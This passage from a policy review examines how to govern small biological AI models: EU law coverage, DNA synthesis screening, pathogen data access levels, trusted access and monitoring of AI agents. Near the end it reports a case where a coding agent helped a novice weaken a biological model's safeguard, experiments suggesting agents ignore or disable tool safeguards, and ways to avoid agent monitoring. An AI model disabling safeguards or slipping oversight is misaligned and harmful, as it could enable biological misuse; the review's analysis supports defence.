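The position in the EU is less clear, because it depends on how the European Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the guidelines' working test leaves out models such as ESM3, which meets the compute requirement but generates proteins instead of language, images or video. Halstead reached the same conclusion from the text of the AI Act before the guidelines existed, but he expected the Act to cover future models that combine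 a chatbot's range with advanced biological abilities.

Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, suggests two ways the Commission could cover the largest biological models without changing the law. It could declare that "language" in its guidelines includes protein and DNA sequences. This reading is strained, since the guidelines' examples mention natural language, but Hopkins notes that the list is not exhaustive. Or the Commission could rely on a clause for models that miss the usual criterion but exceptionally show "significant generality", and explain what generality means within biology. Neither approach would do much to cover tools that perform a single task. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Halstead thought this exemption might plausibly cover biological tools, while Hopkins considers it too narrow to cover ESM3.

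The Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the model already counts as general-purpose. Although the criteria for designation mention models that work with biological sequences, the power can therefore reach a mid-sized language model with a lot of biological knowledge but not AlphaFold 2. For the largest biological models, the Commission would first have to decide case by case that they are general enough, and Hopkins worries that models nobody brings to its attention would stay unregulated.

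## What they propose instead of relying on compute

The 2024 papers say little about what should replace compute thresholds for small models. Sastry and colleagues write that regulating such models "will require other policy approaches" but offer only one idea, in their conclusion. They argue that if governments leave small-scale computing alone, as the paper recommends, a growing number of risky capabilities will come within reach of hardware that nobody oversees, so society should first use the large computers it can govern to develop defences. The paper doesn't specify what those defences would be against a biological threat, or who would build them.

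Heim and Koessler point to capability evaluations and to regulation that does not depend on compute. The evaluations apply only to models that the compute filter has already selected, and none of the other rules they name is specific to biology. One of those rules, liability for harm, is poorly suited to a pandemic. Sastry and colleagues favour acting in advance where the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

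Other authors, some at the same institutions, have since made fuller proposals. Halstead published one post on the blog of GovAI, where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper, and Righetti and colleagues published another. The Frontier Model Forum, which published a brief on AI agents in July 2026, is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, where Sastry worked in 2024. Researchers mainly from Johns Hopkins University, RAND and Oxford proposed restricting pathogen data, and one of them, James Black, also co-wrote the GovAI post with Righetti.

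### Reviewing the published research

If testing a biological model could itself produce dangerous knowledge, a government can start with published research. Halstead proposes that it first list the capabilities that would worry it and estimate how much risk each would add. Officials would then search academic and industry papers for signs that any released model has them. They would repeat the review regularly and keep the results confidential, because even a summary of public work can draw attention to its most dangerous parts. Depending on what they found, they could commission closer tests, issue voluntary guidance or impose legal duties. Halstead thinks governments may eventually have to require official approval before especially risky tools are published.

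Such a review selects models by what they appear to do, so a small model is as likely to be selected as a large one. Its main weakness is that officials learn of a capability only after someone has described it in print, and by then the model's parameters are usually public too. They also learn nothing about tools that companies keep private. Halstead presents the review only as a first step, and it is cheap enough to justify as one. It is probably most useful for deciding which kinds of future model need restrictions.

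Halstead credits researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with a similar idea. In September 2025 the centre and RAND Europe published the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The US government has taken a somewhat different approach in its policy on high-risk life-science research, which Nextgov covered in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, said it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. That leaves much of the assessment to those who do or fund the work, whereas Halstead wants the government to survey the whole field.

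### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer can't infect or poison anyone until somebody makes it. Laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the order for dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the design came from a small model, a large one or no model at all. They also still work after thousands of people have downloaded a model, when controls on the model itself have largely failed.

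Both GovAI posts recommend mandatory screening for these reasons. So does a June 2026 open letter, whose supporters include the heads of major AI companies, according to Heal Security's *Open Letter* (2026).

Screening in the United States began as voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups developed screening software for suppliers. In April 2024, a government framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

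The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out its main duties:

- **Buyers:** Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
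- **Suppliers:** They must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, pass suspicious orders on to the authorities and store their records for eight years or longer.
- **Benchtop machines:** A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

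A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Halstead had criticised the 2024 framework for the same omission. NTI adds that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening, and that a later administration could revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress. NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier and pass it early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

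Funding is also in doubt. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warns that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding.

No equivalent is in force across the EU. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. The United Kingdom started with voluntary guidance in 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell in the US.

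Even universal screening could miss threats, because an AI model may design a protein that differs from every known one. In a 2025 study, Wittmann and colleagues found that the screening tools then in use could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. After an update, the tools detected far more of the versions predicted to be most likely to work like the originals, though they still missed some. Righetti and colleagues cite the study as an example of how AI can help to improve screening, which makes it a modest case of the defences that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. Screening has to keep improving, however, because the models that design proteins are improving too.

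NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different aid to screening, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that embeds a watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to tell where a design came from, but would learn nothing from an unmarked order, because many developers may never adopt the method.

Supporters of screening do not expect it to stop everything. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Meeting both targets would still leave gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, calls screening necessary but only one measure among many. She would spend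 more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural outbreak.

### Restricting new data on pathogens

Sastry and colleagues preferred compute to data as a point of control because anyone can copy data. That is much less of a problem before the data leave the laboratory. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose to act at that stage, with five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data:

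| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything outside the levels below, which is most of biology | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users prove their identity |
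| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Advance screening, inside a secure facility |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to the data instead of taking a copy. Staff would check results before releasing them, and would not release the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous material. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers in England access to health records in a similar way. Training large AI models under these conditions would need much more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories can afford to use.

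They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to all scientists, however they are funded. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a deadline and the right to appeal it. The authors had seen committees at the National Institutes of Health take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, with little chance to challenge the outcome. During a serious outbreak, the board would lift restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because sharing it quickly does more good then.

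The main evidence comes from two models whose developers left out viral data. ESM3, the protein model that crossed the old US biological threshold, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms, poorly predicted how mutations affect human viruses. Both results suggest that a model's abilities with viruses depend on viral training data, whatever the model's size. They are weaker evidence about the higher levels, where the data would consist of laboratory measurements and not just sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that need testing. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if larger models could infer dangerous traits from ordinary data, the levels would need revision.

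The proposal does not restrict data that are already public. Developers can still train on decades of published sequences, and restricting those sequences now would hurt legitimate research while leaving existing copies in circulation. Restrictions on new data can therefore slow the development of new capabilities without removing existing ones. The size of this effect depends on whether data are the bottleneck, which Righetti and colleagues consider likely but unproven. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published openly in one country is available in the others.

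### Verifying who uses the riskiest models

A developer can also control access to the finished model by keeping its parameters on the developer's own servers, rather than publishing them, and checking who people are and why they need the model before letting them use it. Righetti and colleagues recommend such "trusted access" for biological models with serious potential for misuse. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data has proved a fragile safeguard for models with published parameters. A developer that keeps the parameters private can continue to improve its safeguards and withdraw access from users who abuse it.

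This goes against the way most biologists work. Open publication lets others check a model, adapt it to a new problem and run it without asking a competitor for permission. Developers of biological models are also more numerous and varied than the few companies that build leading chatbots, so Halstead doubts that voluntary restraint would hold. He thinks any necessary safeguards would depend heavily on regulation. Experience so far supports his doubt, since documented assessments remain rare even though more than 100 researchers have endorsed testing open models for safety before release.

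How much a rule would harm open science depends on how many models it covers. Halstead thinks most biological tools pose little risk, so a short list of restricted models could leave nearly all of the field unrestricted. Somebody would have to draw up that list before the models are released, and a literature review can help only indirectly with a model that nobody has described yet. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest making the most hazardous data hard to obtain. Developers could then publish more models openly, since users would find it harder to add the dangerous abilities themselves.

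Verified access cannot restrict a model that is already public, and it may not protect a restricted one for long. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that advanced general-purpose systems may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. A developer that keeps its model private but explains in detail how it works may therefore reveal much of what it is trying to protect.

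### Safeguards on agents that use biological models

Many biological models are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret the output. AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan a task, run code and operate other software, can increasingly do this work for the user. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

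Righetti and colleagues argue that agents also matter because they can alter existing biological models and help build new ones. In a small case study, a coding agent helped someone with no background in biology weaken a biological model's safeguard. They judged the risk in that case to be low because better models for the same purpose were already public. They are more concerned that any safeguard that relies on programming being difficult will weaken as agents improve.

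They want the companies that build agents to privately test the agents' ability to use, modify and create biological models. When they wrote in April 2026, companies mostly tested whether their systems gave out dangerous information or helped people operate biological tools. Companies could also train their misuse filters to recognise dangerous modifications, and could reserve the riskiest functions for verified users.

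The Frontier Model Forum describes the monitoring this would require. A chatbot's developer can look for warning signs in a single exchange. With an agent, those signs may be spread across the programs it runs, the data it opens and the order in which it uses its tools, so the developer has to monitor the whole task. For higher-risk work, the developer could keep logs, require extra authorisation or have a person review the task. Safeguards built into the biological tool are unlikely to be enough on their own, because experiments suggest that agents may ignore or disable them.

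This means that overseeing large models also gives regulators some indirect control over small ones. The most capable agents run on general-purpose models trained with enormous amounts of compute, and the EU and three US states already place duties on the developers of such models or soon will. A regulator could expect those developers to include biological tools in their risk assessments, without having to find every small biological model or count the operations used to train it. If an agent refused a dangerous task, a novice who depended on it would lose much of the practical benefit of a biological model that no threshold covers.

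This control is weak against experts, who don't need the agent. It also depends on the developer telling dangerous work from the ordinary research it resembles, and Righetti and colleagues expect that doing so will need further study. A filter that is too strict would obstruct vaccine researchers, who study many of the same viruses. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that its members cannot monitor the wider range of biological tools, only how their own agents interact with them.

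A user can also avoid monitoring by choosing an open-weight general-purpose model as the agent. Anyone who downloads such a model can alter it and run it privately, so its developer can't see the requests or the results. As smaller general-purpose models become able to operate biological tools, some capable agents will also fall below the compute thresholds, and the law will then have as little control over those agents as over the biological models they operate.
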